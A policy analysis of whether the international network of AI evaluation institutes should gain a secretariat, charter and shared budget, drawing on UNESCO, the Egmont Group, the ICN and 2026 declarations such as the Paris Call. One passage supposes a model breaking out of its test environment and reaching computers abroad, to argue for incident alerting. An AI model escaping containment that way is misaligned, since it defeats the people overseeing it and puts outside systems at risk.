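France has more reason to object. Its bill would double, from $204,000 to $414,000, partly because the ceiling reduces the EU's share. The EU and France together would pay 32% of the budget, more than the United States. The members could apply the ceiling to the EU and France combined, but then Japan, Britain and the others would pay still more.

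As a compromise, the Antarctic Treaty's members pay half of the budget in equal shares and the other half on a scale based on national capacity. If the Network did this with GDP as the scale, the American share would be about 28%, but Kenya would owe $204,000. Any formula that splits much of the budget equally would need an exemption for Kenya.

### When a large payer stops

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, lost its largest funder after its members admitted Palestine in October 2011. American laws from the early 1990s barred funding for any UN body that did so, so the United States immediately stopped paying its 22% of the budget. UNESCO froze projects and hiring. Emergency gifts from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and others filled only part of the gap.

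The United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in 2013 because of unpaid dues, and left the agency at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and promised to pay more than $600 million in arrears. In July 2025 it announced it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

Good work would not have protected UNESCO, because the dispute was not about the quality of its literacy teaching. The 22% ceiling did not prevent a crisis, and taking away a member's vote did not bring the money back for at least a decade. A similar rule would probably do little for the Network, because the United States could follow its published work without a vote.

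If the United States left, the increase in payments needed to keep the $4 million budget would depend on the formula. The remaining nine members would have to pay 85% more in total if the budget had been divided by GDP alone, 28% more with the ceiling, and 11% more with equal shares.

If they did not make up the difference, the Network would have about $2.2 million left under the GDP formula. That would cover an office costing $1.5 million, but the money for joint work would fall from $2.5 million to less than $700,000. With the ceiling, about $1.6 million would remain for joint work. A sensible precaution would be to offer permanent contracts only up to the amount the Network could still afford without its largest payer. A reserve of six months' running costs would also give the staff time to finish a project or hand over their files.

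### Should a common fund also pay for projects and poorer members?

IAPS wanted joint funding to do more than support a secretariat. It suggested that a fund could let working groups pursue more ambitious goals and help members who could not otherwise afford to take part. A weakness of the current system is that an institute without money for computing or annotators can join an exercise only on terms that a richer institute offers.

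A fund could help with relatively small grants for translators, computing time and travel, or for an engineer in Nairobi to run Kenya's tests instead of leaving them to Singapore. If that engineer cost $100,000 a year, Kenya would receive several times what it paid under either formula based on GDP. A shared account would also spare members the trouble GPAI's members had paying for one another's centres.

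The smaller institutes lack people as well as money. Japan's Cabinet Office found that the country's institute could not build its own tests or carry out its own evaluations, and blamed shortages of both. A grant can pay for a post, but the institute still has to find someone to fill it, and in many countries AI companies are looking for the same engineers. Using part of the grant to train staff at a stronger institute for several months might therefore achieve more than sending computing credits.

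The fund would also need a better test of which members are poor. IAPS pointed to differences in funding between institutes, but these do not match differences in national wealth. The American centre has one of the smaller budgets in the table, but it would be absurd for Kenya to subsidise it. National income per person would be a fairer basis for grants, with extra help for members that agreed to lead part of an exercise.

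In larger working groups, the institutes most able to do the work would also help decide who got paid for it. Singapore and Britain would be natural candidates for the largest grants, and could end up receiving money from countries with much smaller institutes. Members could avoid this if the lead institutes kept paying their own costs and the fund supported only participants that would otherwise stay out.

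IAPS is right that the fund should cover participation, but making the office depend on the same money would be risky. Assessed contributions could pay for the staff, and voluntary gifts, held in a separate account, could pay for projects and grants. A government that lost interest in a project could then withdraw its gift without affecting the archivist's salary.

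## Would formal status make the Network last, or make it slow and easy to capture?

Supporters of a secretariat and charter claim that these would make the Network more likely to keep producing useful work after an indifferent government took office in an important member country. They argue that permanent staff would keep the files and arrange the next meeting when ministers and directors changed, and that a signed agreement would make it harder for a new government to drop the work.

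Critics claim that formal status would slow the Network down, because staff would need approval for what they do. They also expect a charter to fix the agenda as it stood when members signed it. They think staff would develop interests of their own, such as keeping their jobs and pleasing their funders.

Formal status could both help the Network last and make it slow and easy to capture. Employees who defend an organisation in a crisis may defend it just as hard after it stops being useful.

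### How often international organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died, at an average age of 23 years. Scholars had long assumed that international organisations almost never die.

She included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, another body replaced or absorbed it, or it had shown no activity for more than ten years. By this definition, the Global Partnership on AI would have died when it merged with the OECD's AI programme, although its members went on working together.

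Successors replaced 61 of the defunct organisations, and members dissolved another 58. Forty-eight gradually became inactive, and 40 merged with or joined another body. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired.

Organisations are most fragile when they are young, but most survive their early years. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded 47 that ended within ten years of founding. She followed every organisation for about ten years or more, so the risk of ending in the first decade was roughly 8%.

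She found that scientific and technical organisations had about 40% less risk of ending at any given age than economic ones, after allowing for differences in region, size and other features. They were also more likely than other types to end through a merger or a successor, so if the Network ends, a larger body may well take over its work.

The Network's small size is less encouraging, because organisations with more members survived better, although this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. The same pattern held around the First World War. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 died during the war or in the decade after the peace settlement. Those 16 had seven members on average, compared with 14 for the survivors.

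Only two of the 19 technical organisations did not survive. One was the International Secretariat for the Unification of Pharmacological Terms, which governments had founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. It had nine members when the war began. Travel became difficult, funding fell, and the work soon stopped. The World Health Organization (WHO) took over the task after 1948. Like that organisation, the Network is small, young and technical, and depends on its members being able to meet.

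In a later paper, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that external shocks are a leading cause of organisations ceasing to exist. Her data cannot show whether a secretariat protects an organisation from such shocks, because every organisation she studied had a secretariat or a headquarters. The Network has neither, so it would not have qualified for her study.

### Do staff and rules keep an organisation alive?

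Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, came closer to an answer by comparing organisations with large and small staffs. They sampled 150 organisations from a similar list. By 2014, 36 had closed without a successor, 16 had been replaced, 9 had joined another body, and 89 still existed.

Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were much less likely to cease to exist. Their risk was about a tenth that of smaller organisations in most versions of the analysis, and about a quarter in the version that covers the whole period since 1815. Only four large organisations in the sample had ceased to exist, three of them after a major upheaval. The League of Nations, for example, did not survive the Second World War.

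Debre and Dijkstra suggest that governments hesitate to scrap an organisation they have invested in heavily. They also suggest that its staff can help it survive by brokering compromises between members, finding new uses for it when the old ones disappear, and looking for other funders when one leaves.

This is the best statistical evidence that staff help an organization survive political change, but it gives little support to the proposals to give the Network an office of two to five people. With an office that small, the Network would still be in the group with fewer than 50 staff, whose members cease to exist more often. Debre and Dijkstra chose 50 as the threshold because secretariats below that size mostly arrange meetings and provide services such as translation, as the Network's office would, while larger ones also help to make policy.

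An international body can survive with a small staff. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, had 13 employees when Debre and Dijkstra collected their figures, and it still exists. Its members evidently want it to continue, and that may matter more than the size of its staff.

There are two reasons to treat the effect of staff size with caution. First, governments give large staffs to organisations they value, so staff size may partly reflect political support that would have kept the organisation alive anyway. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have settled it. Second, exact staff numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers are for organisations that failed. The researchers classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable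 staff in the literature, so a large organisation that historians had forgotten could have been misclassified.

Drafters spend a lot of time on charter clauses that let members withdraw, amend the text or end the agreement on a set date, because these are meant to help an organisation adapt. Debre and Dijkstra found that such clauses had no measurable effect on survival. However, most founding treaties include them, which makes their effect hard to measure.

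In roughly their first ten years, organisations that allowed majority votes were more likely to die than those that required consensus. After that, they were less likely to. Debre and Dijkstra suspect that stable voting coalitions take time to form. The Network is two years old, so this is a modest argument for keeping consensus at first.

All of these figures describe formal organisations. Debre and Dijkstra mention other research that found informal intergovernmental organisations to be "remarkably durable", so the lack of a treaty or headquarters does not necessarily mean the Network will be short-lived.

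### Organisations that exist in name only

An organisation can survive without achieving anything. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) used data from 1948 to 2013 to study 70 organisations that aimed to create free trade among their members. She classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead.

An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded as much as economists would expect given the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. It counted as a zombie if it showed some activity but its members traded less than expected. It counted as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive. An organisation's category could change from year to year.

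Gray argues that the quality and independence of the staff explain much of the difference. She had no direct measure of quality, so she used the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees in difficult cities, reasoning that good candidates avoid such places when they can work elsewhere. Organisations were more likely to be zombies if they were in cities with more hardship pay or if their staff had little authority of their own.

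The Caribbean Community, a trade organisation, had trouble staffing its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana. A report it commissioned found that senior posts were hard to fill and that young professionals stayed just long enough to improve their CVs. A Network office in London or Paris would not need to offer hardship pay, but it could also lose young staff, because AI companies hire people with the same skills.

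Gray's measure of success cannot be applied to the Network, because there is no standard estimate of how many tests a group of institutes should run. She also notes that a group may need no bureaucracy if its members only have to coordinate. Agreeing on how to report a test result requires only coordination. Sharing a method that could help an attacker is harder, because each member has to trust the others with it.

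One of her cases is a warning for a network that relies on a rotating coordinator. In 1994 Libya refused to take over the presidency of the Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation in North Africa. Algeria tried to revive the union with a summit in 2001, but Morocco's foreign minister stayed away and the meeting collapsed. The members did not meet in full again until 2012. The union had a formal agreement and a secretariat, but these were not enough to make Libya take its turn.

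In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, which works better for the Network. Of Gray's four categories (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death), "change" fits best, because since the third joint exercise the members have moved from running tests to writing documents together. If they also stopped producing documents and only continued to meet, the Network would look much more like a zombie.

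### The Egmont Group

The organisations in these studies have governments as members. The Egmont Group is a closer comparison because its members are national agencies, the financial intelligence units that investigate suspicious payments.

The units first met on 9 June 1995 and worked together as an informal forum for twelve years. They adopted their first charter in 2007, according to the Egmont Group (2025). The group's secretariat dates from July of that year and is based in Canada, according to its website. The members approved a new charter in 2013 and have revised it three times since.

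Formal status made no obvious difference to recruitment. The Egmont Group had about 100 members when Canada announced it would host the secretariat and 106 when the Toronto headquarters opened, according to Investment Executive's *Flaherty opens Egmont Secretariat headquarters in Toronto*. By July 2025 it had 181, according to the EAG (2025), a Eurasian anti-money-laundering body. In its first twelve years, without a charter or a permanent office, the group gained about 100 members, and in the next eighteen it gained about 75. Growth probably slowed because many of the countries with financial intelligence units had already joined.

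The costs are easier to see. Business Recorder reported that Canada would provide C$5 million over five years for four to six staff, or about C$200,000 a year per person. Today all the members pay for the secretariat. Each owes a basic amount plus a sum based mainly on its country's GDP and partly on its GDP per person, with a minimum and a maximum. Canada's money thus gave the group time to set up a system of dues, which the Network would also need if a single host paid at first.

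In return, the members get services that would be hard to run if they moved to a different country every two years. The staff operate the Egmont Secure Web, which units use to exchange confidential information. They also collect evidence when a member seems to have broken the rules. The charter binds the members, who can suspend or expel a unit that ignores it. In an emergency, the chair can cut off a unit's access to the Secure Web and report to the other members afterwards.

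Critics can point to the same charter. It provides for a committee, working groups, regional groups, reference groups and a board for the Secure Web. Each working group writes an annual plan, which the committee reviews and the heads of all the units approve. To start a project outside the plan, a group needs the committee's endorsement and the heads' prior approval. Under a similar rule, two of the Network's institutes could still run a test by themselves, as Singapore and South Korea did, but a new exercise in the Network's name could wait months for permission.

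The Egmont Group's agenda has continued to change, with members revising its charter in 2018, 2023 and 2025. But they move slowly by the standards of AI, because the latest revision gives existing members until November 2028 to comply.

Formal rules probably make the Egmont Group faster in one respect. It decides by consensus, but its charter lets the chair judge whether an objection has substance and whether the other members have dealt with it. If they have, a single member cannot hold up the decision. One persistent objector may therefore have more power in the Network than in the Egmont Group, even though the Egmont Group is more bureaucratic.

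### The International Competition Network

The International Competition Network (ICN) links the agencies that enforce competition law, for example by blocking harmful mergers and breaking up cartels. It began in 2001, still describes itself as voluntary and informal, and has never had a permanent secretariat.

The International Competition Network (ICN) has written rules. Its founders agreed to a memorandum in 2001, and its members now follow a longer text, which they revised in May 2025. Under the ICN's *Operational Framework* (2025), a new agency accepts the ICN's mission and the duties of members by letter, and a Steering Group decides whether to admit it. An agency can also leave. The ICN therefore has much of what a charter would give the Network, but no permanent staff.

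Member agencies supply ICN's secretariat. *Statement of achievements* (2025) records that the Italian competition authority took over the role in 2024–25, as the "anchor agency" of a team drawn from several agencies. The work continued through the handover. That year members held webinars and a workshop for economists, finished a report on competition in food markets and revised their framework.

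This was a fairly typical year. The ICN's summary of its 2019–20 work (ICN 2020) covers five working groups, on subjects such as cartels and mergers, and separate projects on privacy and cooperation between agencies. The members also issued a statement on Covid-19 during the first year of the pandemic, so they could respond to events without a permanent office.

A column from Competition Policy International (2021) goes further and argues that ICN members deal with each other more directly and more often than members of forums with permanent secretariats do. That is plausible, because agencies without a central office have to do the work themselves. But the column is a favourable account of the ICN rather than a measured comparison, and working without a secretariat has drawbacks. When the ICN (2022) consulted its members about its third decade, it listed their resources and the tools for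 engaging them among its challenges. It is also unclear how far agencies follow the practices the ICN recommends.

The ICN has worked without a permanent secretariat for about twice as long as the Egmont Group did, probably more because their work differs than because its organisers are better. Egmont's financial intelligence units exchange confidential information about people and companies, so they need a secure system that is always running and a way to exclude a careless member. Competition agencies use the ICN mainly to compare methods and write advice, which volunteers can organise.

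The Network currently produces mainly guidance and open questions, so its work is much closer to the ICN's. A clearing house for confidential testing methods would bring it closer to the Egmont Group. The case for permanent staff therefore depends heavily on whether the institutes intend to exchange confidential information.

Two successful networks are weak evidence about survival in general. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticises research that looks only at long-lived organisations, because those that died out may have had the same features. An informal network that dissolved after three years would probably have left few documents to compare.

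### How international bureaucracies go wrong

*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), by the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, is the best-known account of the dangers of permanent staff. It treats international organisations as bureaucracies with power of their own. Governments and the public defer to the staff because the staff seem impartial and expert. That deference lets the staff define problems and decide what counts as a good solution, sometimes in ways that member governments never intended.

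According to a passage that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni quotes, such organisations "often produce undesirable and even self-defeating outcomes". Barnett and Finnemore do not blame this on lazy or corrupt officials. They argue that the rules and specialised knowledge that make a bureaucracy useful can also lead it away from its purpose. They describe five ways in which this happens, which the hypothetical examples below apply to a Network secretariat:

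- **Rules become goals.** The office keeps demanding a standard test report after evaluators have found that it no longer suits new models.
- **General rules ignore local conditions.** The office uses the same fraud tasks everywhere, although people in Kenya and Canada pay for things in different ways.
- **Exceptions become normal.** Staff skip a security check for one urgent file, then for another, until nobody remembers that the check was compulsory.
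- **Staff lose touch with results.** The office judges itself by the number of guides it publishes and never finds out whether they improve anyone's tests.
- **Professional cultures clash.** Engineers want to publish every fault in a model, diplomats want a text that all ten members can sign, and the final report is a muddle.

Some of these problems can occur without a secretariat. For example, in the third joint exercise, the institutes had trouble applying one pass-or-fail scheme to borderline cases. An office of two people is also too small to develop rival cultures, and its staff would hear complaints directly from the institutes. The account applies better to a larger secretariat, which a small one might become.

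It also changes how the findings on survival can be read. When the United States stopped funding the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more and kept working. Debre and Dijkstra present this as an example of staff resisting pressure. They also cite research that found the WHO's staff playing member governments off against each other. Both cases required staff who could act independently of member governments, though most people would call the first resilience and some would call the second manipulation.

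A secretariat with two employees probably could not take over the Network, as some critics fear, or keep it running through a crisis, as some supporters promise. An office too small to manipulate ten governments would also be too small to save the Network if several of them lost interest.

### Safeguards against capture

A small office is still easy to influence. The table lists four forms of capture, the best safeguard against each, and how that safeguard would reduce continuity.

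| Who steers the office | How it could happen | Safeguard | Cost to continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | They invent new tasks to justify their posts | Fixed terms | Moderate |
| Its host | The host's managers decide on pay and promotion | Secondment from several members | High |
| Its largest funder | The funder pays only for work it likes | Expiry dates on gifts | Low for the core office, high for projects |
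| AI companies | They supply models, advice and future jobs | Disclosure | Very low |

Fixed terms limit how long one person can shape the agenda. The Egmont Group's chair serves a two-year term, which can normally be extended once for two more years. The head of its staff works on a contract, and the chair oversees its renewal, which protects the members from an entrenched official. The official can appeal the chair's decision to the heads of the units, which guards against a hostile chair.

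If both people in a two-person office served non-renewable five-year terms, one would leave every two and a half years on average. The members could avoid much of this disruption by limiting only the head's term. An archivist on a permanent contract has less influence over the agenda than the head, and is harder to replace because much of the job is knowing what happened before.

Secondment weakens the host's influence because the staff have different employers and can monitor one another. Secondees are temporary, so they should support a permanent core. The Egmont Group does this by letting members pay for secondments that fill gaps in its secretariat's skills. The head of the staff sets the criteria, so members cannot send whomever they like.

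The ICN's multi-agency team is a cheaper version of the same idea. Several agencies share the work, and staff at the others can stay on when the anchor agency changes. The Network could try this without creating an office, for example by having two other institutes lend staff to the British coordinator.

Legal protection can also reduce a host's control without any loss of continuity. Canada issued the *Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units Privileges and Immunities Order* in 2007, the year the secretariat began. Immunities of this kind commonly protect an organisation's files from the host's courts and police. This protection could be more valuable than a change of staff for an office that held other countries' testing methods.

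Expiry dates work better for gifts than for the organisation itself. If a government pays for a three-year project on AI-generated content, the members have to decide after three years whether the subject still deserves attention. Without an end date, the project could continue just because the money did. When the project ended, its staff would lose their jobs, but the core office's staff would not. As another check, the Egmont Group screens gifts from outside its membership for conflicts of interest before the heads of its member units vote on them.

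An expiry date for the whole Network would be riskier. Only four of the 218 organisational deaths in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study came from expired treaties, but few organisations have an expiry date, so the risk for those that do could be much higher than this share suggests. The largest funder would also have the most bargaining power at each renewal.

### Influence from industry

Company influence is the form of capture that depends least on whether the Network has a secretariat. A company can, for example, withhold its unreleased models from an institute whose reports it dislikes. The Future Society's *Safer together* warns of company influence but also urges the Network to use the companies' expertise and models.

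Industry-linked money was involved from the start. On the day of the San Francisco launch, the American software trade association SIIA (2024) listed the AI Safety Fund among the contributors to the $11 million research package. The fund makes its own grant decisions, but leading AI companies, including Google, support it. There is no sign that this distorted the research on AI-generated content, but it shows that industry money can reach the Network's projects even without a secretariat.

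The informal ICN is also more open to business than the formal Egmont Group. Lawyers, economists and company representatives take part in its work as non-governmental advisers. The ICC (2021), a business organisation that represents more than 45 million companies, celebrated two decades of collaboration with the ICN and praised it as a "public-private partnership". Some of those companies are overseen by the agencies they advise. The Egmont Group accepts only governmental, non-profit bodies as observers, though companies may attend particular meetings as guests.

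Formal rules can therefore make capture by industry harder, though critics suggest the opposite. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because competition agencies have good reason to consult businesses about mergers, while financial intelligence units handle files that no company should see. The Network does both kinds of work, since it needs developers' advice on running models properly but should not let them help decide which faults to report.

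Disclosure would not interrupt any work, since publishing a list of gifts, advisers and access agreements does not require anyone to leave. It is also the weakest safeguard, because it reveals a company's influence without removing it. It would be most useful for access agreements. If an institute had to reveal that a developer could veto parts of its report, the other members would know how much weight to give the results.

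### Did looseness save the Network in 2025?

The Network's future was uncertain from the day it started. The American institute was about to chair it, but SIIA pointed out that Congress had not passed a law to establish that institute and that Donald Trump, then president-elect, had promised to repeal the executive order behind it. During 2025 the American and British institutes both changed their names and priorities. Yet in December 2025, UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* listed the same ten members that had met in San Francisco.

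The Network may have survived because it was so loose. The new American administration had no treaty or dues to reject. It could stay out of the third joint exercise, attend the directors' meeting in Vancouver and then host the meeting in San Diego without announcing a change of policy. If the Network had required payments, a period of weak interest might have led to an unpaid bill and then to a public argument about leaving.

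Strict membership rules could have caused trouble too. The Egmont Group's latest charter contains 18 requirements for the independence of its members. One means that nobody outside a unit should be able to reassign its staff without the agreement of its head. A rule like this in the Network's charter might have helped the American centre resist political pressure, but it might equally have put the centre in breach and given the administration an excuse to leave.

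The less flattering explanation is that the Network kept its members by giving up part of its purpose. Almost any government can support the science of measurement, but reducing the risks of AI is more contentious. Gray found that struggling organisations often rename themselves to try to start afresh. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats a renamed body as the same organisation if its members and mandate stay much the same, and as a new one otherwise. The Network is a borderline case, because its members and methods stayed the same but its stated purpose changed.

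The order of events gives some support to both views. The Network kept its original name and purpose for most of 2025, and nine members joined the third exercise that July despite the changes in Washington and London. This suggests that the loose structure helped, since the other members could carry on without waiting for the United States. The United States became more prominent in December, when it hosted the meeting at which the Network dropped "safety" from its name. The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay involved, but it had never left, so it is impossible to say that it would have done so under the old name.

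If a charter had required consensus to change the Network's purpose, one member could have insisted on keeping "safety", and the United States might then have withdrawn. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers departures between 1815 and 2014, suggests that losing one member often has little effect on how long an organisation survives, while losing several raises the risk that it dies. The exit of a dominant regional power can even prompt the remaining members to reform. The Network would have had a harder time than most organisations, because the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and the remaining nine members would have lost a partner with authority over those companies.

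Keeping ten members on paper is also easy when membership is free and nobody has to attend. About 92% of the formal organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study survived their first ten years. The Network has completed two, so its survival so far is little evidence of whether it could last the next decade without staff or a charter.

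## What have member governments agreed to so far?

By early December 2026, eight of the Network's ten members, all except South Korea and the United States, had signed at least one of two new declarations on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Neither declaration gives the Network a secretariat or a charter. In the Paris Call of November, four members recognised that the Network can help make tests comparable and promised a shared public repository of findings. In the Call for Control of September, five members asked UN countries to consider a new international institution. Canada signed both declarations.

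### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. About 50 leaders, company executives and researchers took part, in person or by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but the Dutch government's list is the official one.

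Company leaders signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, which is normal for a political declaration but not for a treaty. The Call therefore has no more legal force than the Network's founding texts.

The signatories "recognize the role" that existing networks, including NAAIMES, "can play" in making evaluation methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. This does not instruct the Network to do anything, and hardly could, since six of its ten members did not sign. It still has some value, because an institute's director who needs a minister's support for an extra post can now point out that the head of government has named the Network as useful.

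The Network already works mainly on making results comparable, but making them accessible to other regions would take more work. Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone are outside the Network, and Finland and the Netherlands take part only through the EU. A ministry in Sierra Leone that wanted to use the Network's July guide would probably need training and someone to answer its questions. The signatories did not decide who would provide either.

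Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). They committed to explore closer work between the British institute and its partner body, AI Norway, including sharing best practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Network. A direct link to the best-funded institute may well be more useful to Norway than a junior place in the Network, and Britain could offer it without asking nine other members.

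### Who would run the shared repository?

The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They suggested the repository could hold benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

This is the most concrete promise in the Paris Call, and the closest to the work a secretariat might do. For example, a repository would list both pass rates that the Canadian and French teams published for one agent, and a reader might mistake the gap for a real difference in the agent's behaviour. Somebody would have to ask both teams how they had counted, then correct the figures or add a note.

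The Network's members have not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, so a standard format will take some negotiating. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom have now promised to use a common format with five governments that are not Network members in their own right.

The signatories did not define "non-sensitive", so each can presumably decide what to withhold. The repository will probably start with material that institutes already publish, such as Britain's Inspect software. It would not replace a clearing house for confidential methods.

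The Paris Call does not specify a host, budget, deadline or editor for the repository it promises. One government could fulfil the promise with a website. France has a claim to host it as the convener, Britain has more staff, and the OECD already runs a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Any of them could set up the site fairly quickly, but keeping it accurate after the next change of government is harder, and the signatories made no provision for that.

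### A possible mechanism for incidents

The Paris signatories were more cautious about incidents. They recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but they have not promised to create one or to decide on one by any date.

The incidents they had in mind are serious cyberattacks, failures to keep an AI system under control, and early signs of severe harm. Reports might pass between companies, between governments, or between a company and a government. If a model broke out of its test environment in California and reached computers in Tokyo, for example, Japanese officials would want to know within hours. A network that meets two or three times a year alongside conferences cannot send warnings that quickly. An alert service would need people on duty day and night, which is a much stronger reason to have permanent staff than drafting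 guidance is.

But it might not be a reason for the Network to have them. The signatories want to build on existing arrangements for incident response, and the Network has mostly produced tests and guidance. The OECD looks better placed, since its Secretary-General has already shown interest in an incident centre. National cybersecurity agencies also have their own channels. The institutes could still help by working out why a model behaved as it did, after someone else reported the incident.

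### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reported that the signatories of the Paris Call had set no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, had criticised the Call for having no means of enforcement.

The wording of the Paris Call largely supports CeSIA's position. Developers promised to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. Anthropic, which had declined to submit a model to the British institute two months earlier, could sign this clause without changing its approach. Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call therefore does little to improve the institutes' access to unreleased models.

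Developers committed more firmly to building ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. That promise depends on each country having such standards, and it will have little effect if every government waits for the others to act. Britain, for example, wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

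A secretariat could not force anyone to comply either. But it could keep a public record of which governments and companies had published their evaluations, because public embarrassment works as a penalty only if someone tracks who has published.

### The Call for Control

The prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) names 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of them represent members of the Network:

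- Anthony Albanese, Prime Minister of Australia
- Mark Carney, Prime Minister of Canada
- Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission
- William Ruto, President of Kenya
- Lawrence Wong, Prime Minister of Singapore

France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are not among the signatories of the Call for Control. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted their absence but cautioned that not signing is different from opposing the idea. That caution was sensible, since France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call in November, which lists the Call for Control among the efforts that helped prepare for it. The Call for Control also remained open to other leaders after its launch.

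Its signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess it. They wanted governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions can get trusted evaluations. They also wanted UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

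The request for mandatory testing goes well beyond anything in the Paris Call, but the request for an institution is much more tentative. The leaders asked other governments to explore it and did not propose members, a budget or a headquarters. They left open whether the institution would be part of the UN or a separate organisation founded by UN members.

### Would a new institution absorb, replace or rely on the Network?

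A new organisation would probably rely on the institutes at first, at least for verification. To check a developer's statement that a model cannot help build a biological weapon, it would need engineers, specialists in biology, secure computers and access to the model. The larger institutes have spent three years building up these resources. The new organisation could instead set the rules for a test, ask two institutes in different countries to run it, and compare their results. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends samples from nuclear inspections to approved laboratories in its member states.

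This would also make the Network's unfinished work more urgent, because institutes would have to use the same rules for counting failures if a test result could trigger a meeting of heads of government.

The institution could replace the Network in setting standards. Companies and regulators would give more weight to testing standards backed by 100 governments than to a guide by ten institutes. The institutes might still write the first drafts, but they would no longer decide the final text.

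The Network does not do the third job, calling states together when AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. That requires foreign ministers and heads of government, and the institutes' directors have no authority to summon them.

Absorption by a larger institution seems less likely in the near future, partly because there is little to absorb. If the members set up a small office first, such an institution could take it over, as the OECD did with the Global Partnership on AI. The office might equally help the members negotiate as a group over what they would contribute.

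Any such institution is also some way off. The UN's current forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the co-chairs should then work towards common understandings on priority areas, which would be far short of a founding agreement. The basic difficulty, according to the essay, is that universal membership makes the forum legitimate but also makes substantial agreement harder.

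The Network's members could lose several years if they wait for the UN to act before making their own decisions. A temporary arrangement with a review after three years would allow for a larger institution later without depending on one being created.

### The G7 summit in Évian

As the G7 summit closed in June 2026, its host, Macron, called for more international regulation of AI and said that nobody could ignore its effects on democracy any longer, according to GNA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). Shortly before, Anthropic had restricted foreign access to some of its most advanced models at the direction of the US government. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that Macron pressed the United States to share such systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the summit that countries needed an "international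 forum" for drawing up guardrails.

These were appeals by one president and one chief executive, so they do not commit the G7 governments. They also concerned rules, whereas the Network works on measurement. But the G7 could give the Network a formal task, as it gave one to the Financial Action Task Force when it created that body. Five of the seven G7 countries belong to the Network.

### Britain's plans for the G20

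The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, for 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to secure a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker.

On 30 November he gave more detail. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

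- people can intervene when AI goes wrong
- developers disclose risks and report incidents
- independent evaluators carry out safety checks
- developers guard against misuse

No other government has to accept any of this yet. Burnham is asking for support, and the British institute is due to publish standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes US reservations, competing Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

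The compact could help the Network or draw attention away from it. Independent safety checks need evaluators, and many G20 countries have no institute, so the Network's guidance and its members' testers would be useful. But the British institute is producing the standards for Miami alone, which is quicker than consulting nine other members, even though Britain coordinates the Network. If this becomes a habit, the Network will have had no part in the most important British documents on testing.

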